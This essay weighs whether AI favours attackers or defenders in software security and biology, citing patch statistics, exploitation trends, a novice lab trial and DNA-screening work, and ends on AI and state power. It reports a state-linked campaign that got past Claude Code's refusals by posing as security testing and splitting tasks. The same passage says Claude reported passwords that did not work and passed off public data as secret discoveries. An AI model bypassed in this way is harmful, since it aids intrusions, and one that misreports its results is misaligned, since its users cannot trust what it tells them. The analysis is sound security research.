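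Recent reports alone cannot explain the low numbers. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of those 1,596 flaws after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the May reports may have been duplicates.

Maintainers' limited time is a better explanation. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Companies that fix their own code can move faster, and those using Anthropic's Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. But money does not remove the problem. By October, Glasswing partners and Anthropic had together found over 135,000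 flaws, while Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches.

AI can write patches, and many Glasswing partners use it to do so. Someone still has to check that each patch closes the flaw, doesn't break anything else and can be maintained for years. AI therefore speeds up finding flaws more than repairing them, and attackers don't have to repair anything.

### Doubts about Anthropic's numbers

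Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe its models are unusually good at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written in June, Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but this is hard to establish either way without the missing data.

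Some of the secrecy is justified because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's partial solution is a public ledger of digital fingerprints, short codes computed from the details of each finding. Once the details are published, anyone can recompute the code to check that Anthropic has not changed them. This proves when Anthropic committed to a claim, but not that the flaw was serious or real.

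VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, examined the ledger in November. It counted 217 entries marked as fixed, compared with the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, and about 1,650 marked as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of the company's own findings, so the duplicates suggest that the count of candidates overstates the number of distinct flaws. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, sees them as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first, but matches among Anthropic's own findings are not evidence of that.

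In his own records, which may be more useful, Garrity traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of all those published in 2026 up to that point. Partners may have published others without crediting Anthropic, and many flaws remain confidential. The project had tens of thousands of candidate vulnerabilities, but by then its visible contribution to the public record was small.

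### The race to install it

A patch protects the people who install it but puts everyone else at greater risk, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the changed lines usually point to the flaw. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that this method suits AI because a system looking for a known flaw (an n-day) can concentrate on the changed code and the maker's notes, whereas the search for an unknown one (a zero-day) may cover the whole program.

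In November 2026 Google reported finding attackers' software on an exposed server. The software analysed patches for popular web applications, wrote exploits and launched them against websites without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google had not seen attackers automate the whole process before. It added that the AI tools attackers now use tend to be faster but less stealthy, and that the traces they leave make them easier to detect.

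Defenders cannot speed up patch installation as easily. Administrators have to test a patch, find a time to take the system offline and sometimes persuade a manager that the interruption is worth it. AI-assisted discovery also gives them more patches to install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual.

Flaws discovered by defenders can end up helping attackers. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in products from BeyondTrust, whose software lets staff control computers remotely. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven. For comparison, CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to install the fix for Copy Fail.

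AI gives attackers their clearest advantage after a flaw is disclosed but before users install the patch. The main exception is software that the supplier runs itself. A cloud company can patch its own servers, often without announcing the flaw, and its customers do not have to do anything.

### Whether attacks have increased

If AI had tipped the balance sharply towards attackers, a rise in attacks should eventually follow. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026. Its main monthly figures, as Help Net Security and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) report them, are these:

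| Vulnerabilities per month | Earlier figure | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | 113% |
| Exploited | 10.5 (average for 2025) | 18 (average for January to August 2026) | 71% |
| Exploited as zero-days | 8 (average for 2025) | 11 (average for January to August 2026) | 38% |

The increases are not directly comparable, because the first is between two single months and the others are between averages. Only 0.23 per cent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had been seen in real attacks.

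Most of the growth in exploitation came from n-days. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 exploited n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits more quickly, which would fit the automated system it later found.

Much of the rise in zero-days in 2026 comes from August, which had 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Without August, the 2026 average would be a little over 9 a month, compared with 8 the year before. August could be the start of a trend or just an unusually bad month.

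In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had discovered with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is 1.3 per cent, roughly the same as for vulnerabilities in general. VulnCheck's Garrity concluded that advanced models were for now more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

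But VulnCheck also found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers may be working faster, or the surge in disclosures may have given them more recent flaws to choose from. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed about the same, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent.

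### What the figures cannot show

None of these counts shows how much was due to AI. Attackers do not announce which tools they used, and public vulnerability records have no standard label for flaws that AI found. Disclosures can also rise for administrative reasons. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* mentions Google's warning about automatic numbering, which has produced about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel, none linked to an observed zero-day attack.

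The exploitation figures are so small, at only 10 or 20 cases a month, that one busy group of attackers or one supplier's patch schedule can change the total noticeably. Exploitation might also have grown because attackers had more published flaws to choose from, even if their methods had not changed.

Investigators also use different methods. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 known exploited vulnerabilities in six months and Google counted 141 in eight, so their percentages do not measure the same thing. Neither can count attacks that nobody noticed. In ITPro, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two explanations for the modest rise in zero-day attacks. AI may not yet be good enough to find many important zero-days, or attackers may be finding and using them quietly. He considers the second less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws.

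These studies count vulnerabilities rather than victims, so a flaw used against one embassy counts as much as one used against 10,000 shops. The firewall break-ins of early 2026 would not count at all, because the attacker guessed passwords instead of using a vulnerability.

A low rate of exploitation is also ambiguous. Defenders may have patched the flaws in time, or the flaws may never have been useful to attackers, in which case finding them achieved much less. To tell these apart, someone would have to compare similar software that had and had not been scanned with AI, and track both for long enough to see which suffered more attacks.

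### What AI agents can do inside a network

A single exploit often gives attackers control of only one machine. To reach valuable data, they may then have to steal passwords, gain further permissions and move through the network while keeping their access. AISI tests this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a long series of such steps. Anthropic noted in May 2026 that, according to AISI, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges from start to finish.

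The ranges had no active defenders to watch for alarms, close accounts or disconnect machines while the agent worked. The result is therefore strong evidence about unmonitored networks, which are common, and much weaker evidence about a bank with a security team on duty all night.

Real attackers had used AI agents in this way the year before. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against large companies and government agencies. Its operators got round the model's refusals by pretending to run legitimate security tests and splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless. The agents did most of the hands-on work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data, and people made the main decisions.

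Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied mostly on existing hacking tools, and Claude mainly let it work faster and with less labour, much like the less skilled attacker in Amazon's firewall case. These findings come from Anthropic, which was reporting on the misuse of its own product and could see only the part of the operation that went through its systems.

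Attackers also don't always pay for the AI they use. In several cases that Google's investigators dealt with in 2026, intruders broke into companies' cloud accounts and used their AI services, sometimes running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Comparing the costs of attack and defence would therefore be misleading if it assumed that both sides pay the listed price.

### Why attackers can use AI more freely

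Chismon argues that attackers get clearer signals of success than defenders and lose less when they fail. His argument is mainly about running networks. Martin reports that Chismon opened it with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Chismon adds that if a defensive mistake shuts down a company's computers, some board members will think it about as bad as an attack, and they will have someone to blame.

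The argument is weaker for repairing code. A programmer can run an exploit before and after a patch to see whether it still works, and run the program's other tests to see whether the patch broke anything. The results are imperfect evidence, but they are much clearer than the evidence about whether a whole network is secure. Programmers also work on copies, so a bad patch need not harm anyone until someone installs it.

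Failure can set attackers back too. A noisy attempt can alert a security team, expose the attacker's servers or waste a zero-day that took months to find. Espionage groups have more to lose from this than criminals who try thousands of targets.

Defenders can also limit the harm from some of their own mistakes. Chismon's agency recommends judging each automated step by factors such as how many systems it could affect and how easily someone could reverse it. It is fairly safe to have an AI system summarise reports on new threats, but not to let it change the rules on a hospital's firewall. Chismon thinks that making agents safe enough to act by themselves on live networks is still an unsolved problem, and that organisations should not wait for a solution before improving their ordinary security.

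In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone are more worried about organisations that are slow to modernise. They depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. This may have been a reasonable gamble when a skilled attacker's time was too expensive to spend on a small manufacturer, but cheap AI agents make such targets more worthwhile to attack.

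Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into the manufacturer takes a skilled person 40 hours at $100 an hour and brings in $3,000 on average. The attacker would lose $1,000, so they are better off looking elsewhere. If an agent does most of the work and cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes a profit of $2,500. The manufacturer's defences then no longer protect it, even though they are as strong as before.

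Murphy and Stone add that these organisations cannot catch up just by copying what the best defenders do today. If attackers can produce exploits sooner, a patching schedule that is good enough now may soon be too slow. The argument assumes only that some defenders adopt new tools much more slowly than attackers do, not that AI helps attackers more than defenders in general.

### A contest between AI agents

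To compare attack and defence directly, researchers can give the same AI both jobs. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this in *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), setting AI agents against each other in hacking contests where each team had to protect its own machine while breaking into its opponent's.

The defending agents patched a vulnerability significantly more often than the attacking agents broke in. But this counted a patch as a success even if it disabled the machine's service or left the attacker another way in. When the defenders also had to keep the service running and stop every intrusion, the difference between the two sides was not statistically significant.

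This is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem. The study covered fairly few contests, so it could easily have missed a real difference. No business depended on the contest machines, which also contained deliberate flaws. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the AI security software used in the contests, and the researchers concluded that defenders should adopt such software.

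The change in the result is more informative than the final score. Defence looked easy when it meant fixing a vulnerability, but much harder when it meant fixing every vulnerability while customers kept using the service. This supports Chismon's point that real defenders have to protect more than the security of one machine.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

Software makers have the full source code of their products, their test results and the programmers who wrote the code. Outsiders who attack a commercial product often have only the finished program, which is harder to analyse. The makers' advantage never existed for open-source software, and attackers can also steal source code. AI may reduce the advantage further by becoming better at reading finished programs.

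Software makers have a more durable advantage because they can search a program for flaws before releasing it. If they fix a flaw at that stage, attackers never get a chance to use it, and the makers don't have to announce it or leave customers waiting for a patch. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for this. AI can also help rewrite old programs in languages that prevent certain common memory errors, so nobody has to find those errors one at a time.

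For these reasons, people who disagree about the present often expect defenders to do well in the end. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, predicts that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but only after a critical period of risk while developers repair existing software. Anthropic expects much the same. Anthropic and deSouza's company both sell AI and security products, so they have a commercial interest in promoting both long-term optimism and short-term urgency.

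The reasoning is still plausible. Attackers can search the large stock of old code now, but new code could have far fewer flaws if developers check it properly. As in Faghani's model, though, defenders have to repair flaws faster than programmers add them. Companies are using AI to write much more software, including new AI products that have their own flaws. Google's study tracked over 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, although attackers had used only a handful.

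### Which defenders gain

Early access to the best models gives defenders a lead, but it may be short. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Defenders have to use that time both to find flaws and to install patches, and those best able to do so are mostly the ones that were already well protected. A large software company, for example, can search its own code, write patches and send them to customers automatically, and may well be ahead of attackers already.

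Open-source maintainers have the code and the knowledge but often lack time. Vulnerability reports help them only if someone also pays for checking and fixing the problems. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund with $35 million in credits for Anthropic's models. Credits are useful for writing and testing patches, but they do not pay volunteers for their time.

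A small hospital or school is in a worse position, because it does not write its own software and lacks the staff to install patches quickly. An AI tool that finds flaws is therefore of little use to it. It benefits when its suppliers sell safer products or update them automatically, and when it moves services such as email to a cloud company that does the patching. Until then, its best protection is to take the kind of basic precautions that the owners of the 600 firewalls neglected.

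Some equipment will stay exposed however good the tools become. If the maker of a hospital scanner has gone out of business, there may be nobody who can write a patch for it. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from its network or replace it, but it may take years to find the money for a replacement.

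## Whether AI favours attack or defence in biology

Many researchers expect biology to favour attackers more than software does, mainly because defences for human bodies can't be tested and distributed as quickly as software patches. A software company can test a patch in hours and send it to millions of machines over the internet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, has warned that biological weapons are the greatest concern because of the damage they could do and the difficulty of defending against them, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

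### Why people are harder to protect than computers

When a new disease appears, defenders have to identify it, design a vaccine, test it on volunteers, manufacture it in bulk and persuade people to take it. AI can probably help most with the design, but that step was already quick. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Designing it instantly would have saved less than a week out of eleven months.

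The other steps are slow for reasons that better software does not remove. A bad vaccine may injure healthy people, whereas an engineer can restore a server that a bad patch may crash. Trials take months because volunteers' immune systems need weeks to respond and researchers have to watch for side effects. An attacker can skip the trials because a weapon does not have to be safe or work on everyone.

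Software makers can also replace a badly written program with a safer one, but people will keep much the same lungs and immune systems.

An outbreak can also spread from the least protected places to everyone else, but only if the disease is contagious. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, and antibiotics can protect people who get them soon enough after exposure. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The claim that biology favours attack therefore applies mostly to contagious agents to which few people are immune.

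### A vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership that funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to get a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new threat. That is about a third of the time the first Covid vaccines took, but an epidemic could still spread during those 100 days.

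Suppose that 100 people are infected when scientists recognise the disease, that nobody is immune or changes their behaviour, and that the total number of people infected doubles every d days. After t days, the total is:

100 × 2^(t/d)

| Doubling time | Doublings in 100 days | Total infected by day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 | about 105 million |
| 10 days | 10 | about 102,000 |
| 20 days | 5 | 3,200 |

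Covid cases doubled about every three days in some countries early in the pandemic. At that rate the formula gives more cases than there are people in the world by around day 79, so it must become unrealistic well before then. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home and fewer are left to infect. But the vaccine would only be ready for approval on day 100, and most people would wait months longer for a dose.

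Because the total depends on t divided by d, slowing the spread can reduce it as much as speeding up the vaccine. If cases double every five days, a vaccine in 50 days would hold the total at approval to about 102,000. Measures that stretched the doubling time to ten days would do the same with a vaccine that took 100 days. Earlier detection would also help, since recognising the disease when only three people had it would reduce the total on day 100 from 105 million to about 3 million. A faster vaccine is still useful, but in a fast epidemic it arrives too late to be the first defence.

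### Defences that work against any germ

Some defences work before anyone has identified the disease. Air filters and well-fitting masks trap particles whatever germ they carry. Governments can install filters and stockpile masks years before an attack, and they can routinely test sewage or hospital samples for unfamiliar genetic material. These measures weaken the argument that AI favours attack, because defenders don't have to race to develop them after an outbreak begins.

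Defences against an epidemic don't have to be perfect. A computer intruder may need only one unpatched flaw, but an epidemic dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect 2.5 others, preventing more than 60 per cent of infections makes the outbreak shrink. Cleaner air and masks that each prevented 40 per cent would together be enough, if their effects were independent, because each person would then infect only 0.9 others (2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6).

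The more contagious a disease is, the larger the share of infections defenders must prevent to stop an outbreak growing. If each person would normally infect six others, that share is more than 83 per cent. An attacker might choose a disease that contagious, or one that spreads by some route other than the air. The defences also depend on people's cooperation, and many refused to wear masks during the Covid pandemic. No country has yet equipped itself thoroughly enough to show how well these defences would work against a deliberate attack.

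AI may help with detection and treatment. Britain recently set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

### Why attacks have been rare

There have been few successful biological attacks, which is odd if biology favours attackers so much. One explanation is that few people want to commit one. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says most people don't want to do terrorism because "They're busy." Those who do want to commit an attack rarely have the necessary biological training and resources.

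Another explanation is that biological weapons are difficult to make and unreliable. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody, and it then turned to a chemical weapon. Much of laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps a lot with research and planning, but that most of the later steps are physical. A project that depends on seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding overall.

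This argument depends heavily on how many steps AI improves. If AI made one of the seven steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would only double, from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. But if AI raised the chance at every step from 50 to 70 per cent, it would be about 8 per cent, ten times as high. Olvera's calculation allows only one attempt at each step, but a patient attacker could try again.

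Amodei worries that AI will give expert help to people who are malicious but otherwise average. More of them might then be able to attack, as in the earlier example of a tool available to 100 million people. Malicious people's lack of skill may not be the only protection. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't prove that any of the scientists wanted to develop a weapon.

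### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI supplies the missing skill comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

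The participants worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that laboratories commonly use as a harmless carrier of genes. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

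Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) managed all three, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

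After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped, but it may have made no difference or even reduced success, and it is unlikely to have improved the chance of success more than 2.6-fold. If a gain of 1.42 multiplied across three tasks, people with AI would be almost three times as likely to complete them all. The pooled estimate for the core tasks together was only 1.32, which gives no sign that gains built up across tasks, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

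The trial's main statistical weakness is its small number of successes. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. In other ways the participants were worse off, because they had only eight weeks and could work only during sessions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do laboratory work can teach things that written advice does not.

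### What has changed since 2025

The AI models may have been as much of a problem as the participants' practical skills. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a new analysis of the trial's chat records and notebooks by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. It looks closely at the DNA task, which began with a choice of materials and method that participants could make entirely at a computer.

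Choosing the right materials and method seems to have been a bigger obstacle for the AI group than the original analysis suggested. Of the 60 people in the group who requested materials, that analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that only 29 finally used a combination and method that could have worked. The 12 successes were 41 per cent of those 29. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate may be too high, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

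Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This makes the original trial less reassuring, but it does not show that novices with newer models would succeed. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

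Models have improved at answering questions about laboratory work. In the Virology Capabilities Test, participants work out what has probably gone wrong in a described experiment and how to fix it. Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts. By the spring of 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

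Beating most virologists on the test did not make a model a good enough tutor for novices, since o3 was among the models available in the trial. Novices who took the test with AI help scored only 28 per cent, far below what the best models score alone, so people evidently have trouble getting the right answer out of a model or recognising it. Scores from different reports may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses only the 107 questions, out of 279, that require no images. It also describes the test as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack.

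Studies without laboratory work have mixed results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. But people who do separate tasks accurately may still be unable to write a workable plan. In a RAND study that used models from the summer of 2023, experts found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI.

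*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a newer study mostly by Amazon researchers, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers asked people with a little scientific training to plan attacks, some with an AI model and some with ordinary internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive contamination. This is mildly reassuring about biology, but the study did not rule out an improvement there, and nobody tried to carry out the plans.

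### How developers judge their own models

In its 2026 safety reports, Anthropic distinguishes help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In June, it treated Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that they did not reach CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it classified Claude Opus 5 the same way. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

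Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities is a decision about which precautions to take, and it does not mean that a novice has used the model to make a weapon. The safeguards that several companies added in 2025 were also precautions.

These are the companies' own judgements about products they sell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so the company both sets the threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it. A company may want to play down the danger so it can release a model, or play it up to make the model look powerful. Outsiders would have to repeat the tests to check these judgements. The Active Site trial covered only novices, which leaves the concern about well-resourced attackers untested. Trained biologists need less help and can spot bad advice, so AI might take them further.

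Most people use these models with safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Anthropic's November model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations can apply for a less restricted version. Such filters make misuse harder, but they also hinder ordinary scientists, some of whom work on vaccines. They can also fail. SFist describes experts who obtained detailed and worrying answers from several chatbots, though the companies replied that the information was already public and did not enable real-world harm.

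### A repair to DNA screening

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested an AI-assisted attack against an existing defence in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). DNA suppliers use software to check orders for dangerous sequences, but AI can now redesign proteins so that their sequences look different while their function may stay the same. The researchers examined whether the software would flag the redesigned sequences.

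Researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and tested them on four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. The systems missed thousands of them. The researchers then worked with the screening companies to fix the problem. GlobalSpec reports that the updated systems caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences in a second test.

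The remaining 3 per cent is hard to interpret because the test took place entirely on computers. Nobody made the proteins, just as nobody made the toxic molecules that Urbina's model proposed, so nobody knows how many of those that screening missed would be harmful. A larger gap is that screening software looks for known proteins of concern, so it may miss dangerous proteins that do not resemble them. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting future proteins of concern a significant challenge. Screening also cannot stop orders that never pass through it, which is why the gaps in the American rules matter.

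Defenders did well here partly because the defence was software. The researchers found the weakness before any known attack, only a few companies had to install the repair, and nobody had to be vaccinated. This suggests that defenders should try to stop biological attacks at the few points where an attacker must use a computer system that someone else controls. The case is not evidence that defenders could respond as quickly once a disease was spreading.

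### Which premises carry the argument

The strongest argument that AI favours attack is about timing. Vaccines take months to test, make and distribute, and AI does little to shorten the slowest steps. A fast-spreading disease can reach millions of people in that time, as Covid showed even with a natural virus. This argument does not depend on what AI does for attackers.

Whether AI lets many more people start such an epidemic is much less certain. The 2025 trial makes it unlikely that models from that year had a very large effect on novices, but nobody has published a similar test of current models or of people who already have laboratory training. The rarity of past attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Some people may never have tried because an attack was too difficult, just as the would-be fraudster in Morrow's model stays honest while fraud takes too much effort.

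The case for defence, too, rests on the untested assumption that governments will install enough general protection in advance and that people will use it. Filtering the air in a country's schools, hospitals and offices would take years, so governments have to decide whether to pay for it before anyone knows how much AI helps attackers.

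## Whether AI gathers power or spreads it

If AI lets a few people threaten everyone else, governments will probably watch people more closely and restrict who may use the best models. Both responses would concentrate power. But even without any threat of attack, AI could concentrate power or spread it, depending on what it costs and who can get it.

### Orwell's rule

Two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that the newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons but had hardly discussed how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought this was the most urgent question because, in his reading of history, despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows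 and hand grenades democratic ones.

Siege guns fit the rule fairly well. A medieval lord with a stone castle could defy his king for months. By the mid-fifteenth century heavy guns could break such walls, and few people besides kings could afford many of them. The French king used his to help recover Normandy from the English in about a year. Engineers then designed lower, thicker walls that could withstand cannon, but these were so expensive that they also favoured rulers who could raise heavy taxes. Causation also ran the other way, since a king needed a working tax system before he could buy the guns.

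Orwell's best examples are the musket and the rifle. Craftsmen almost anywhere could make a flintlock musket, and he thought this made the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. They won only sometimes, and European empires conquered most of Africa in the same period.

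Japan does not fit the rule, which predicts that guns would have weakened its warlords. Guns arrived there in the 1540s, Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and a peasant could learn to shoot much faster than he could learn archery. But the leaders who united the country later that century drilled large groups of foot soldiers with guns. In 1588 one of them, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, ordered officials to take weapons away from farmers. The cheap weapon helped whoever could organise the most people to use it, and the winner could then stop others from keeping it.

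Orwell's forecast for the atomic bomb was also partly wrong. He expected two or three super-states to divide the world and the outlook for subject peoples to become even more hopeless, but within thirty years most of Europe's colonies were independent. The cost of the dominant weapon evidently affects the distribution of power less than he thought.

AI is hard to place in his scheme because a model is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a second battleship cost about as much as the first. Whether AI resembles the battleship or the rifle therefore depends on who is allowed to have copies and who has enough computers to run them.

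### What large fixed costs do

Suppose, for illustration, that training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10 a year. To recover its costs within a year, a developer with one million customers must charge each $1,010, while a developer with 100 million must charge only $20. The larger developer can undercut the smaller one and still make a profit. Costs like these tend to leave a market with few firms, and a government can pressure a few firms more easily than hundreds of them.

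Publishing a model's weights removes only part of this advantage. Anyone can download them, but running 10,000 copies of a large model takes a data centre. The police might therefore be able to run a million capable assistants from the same free model that gives a dissident one.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. After an area had more unrest, its police bought more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, as well as more high-resolution cameras. Police forces that bought the AI later hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

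It is harder to establish whether the AI then reduced unrest. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is beyond police control. They predicted how much unrest each area's weather would produce, then checked whether the weather produced less unrest where police already had more AI.

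Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and cameras cut the effect by half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, suppressed unrest.

Nobody assigned the AI at random, though, so areas that bought a lot of it may have differed in other ways. In two of the four main versions of the analysis, the estimate for AI without cameras is also not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The study counts reported events, so it cannot show whether people were less angry or just more afraid. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

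The contracts also strengthened the companies that won them. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest.

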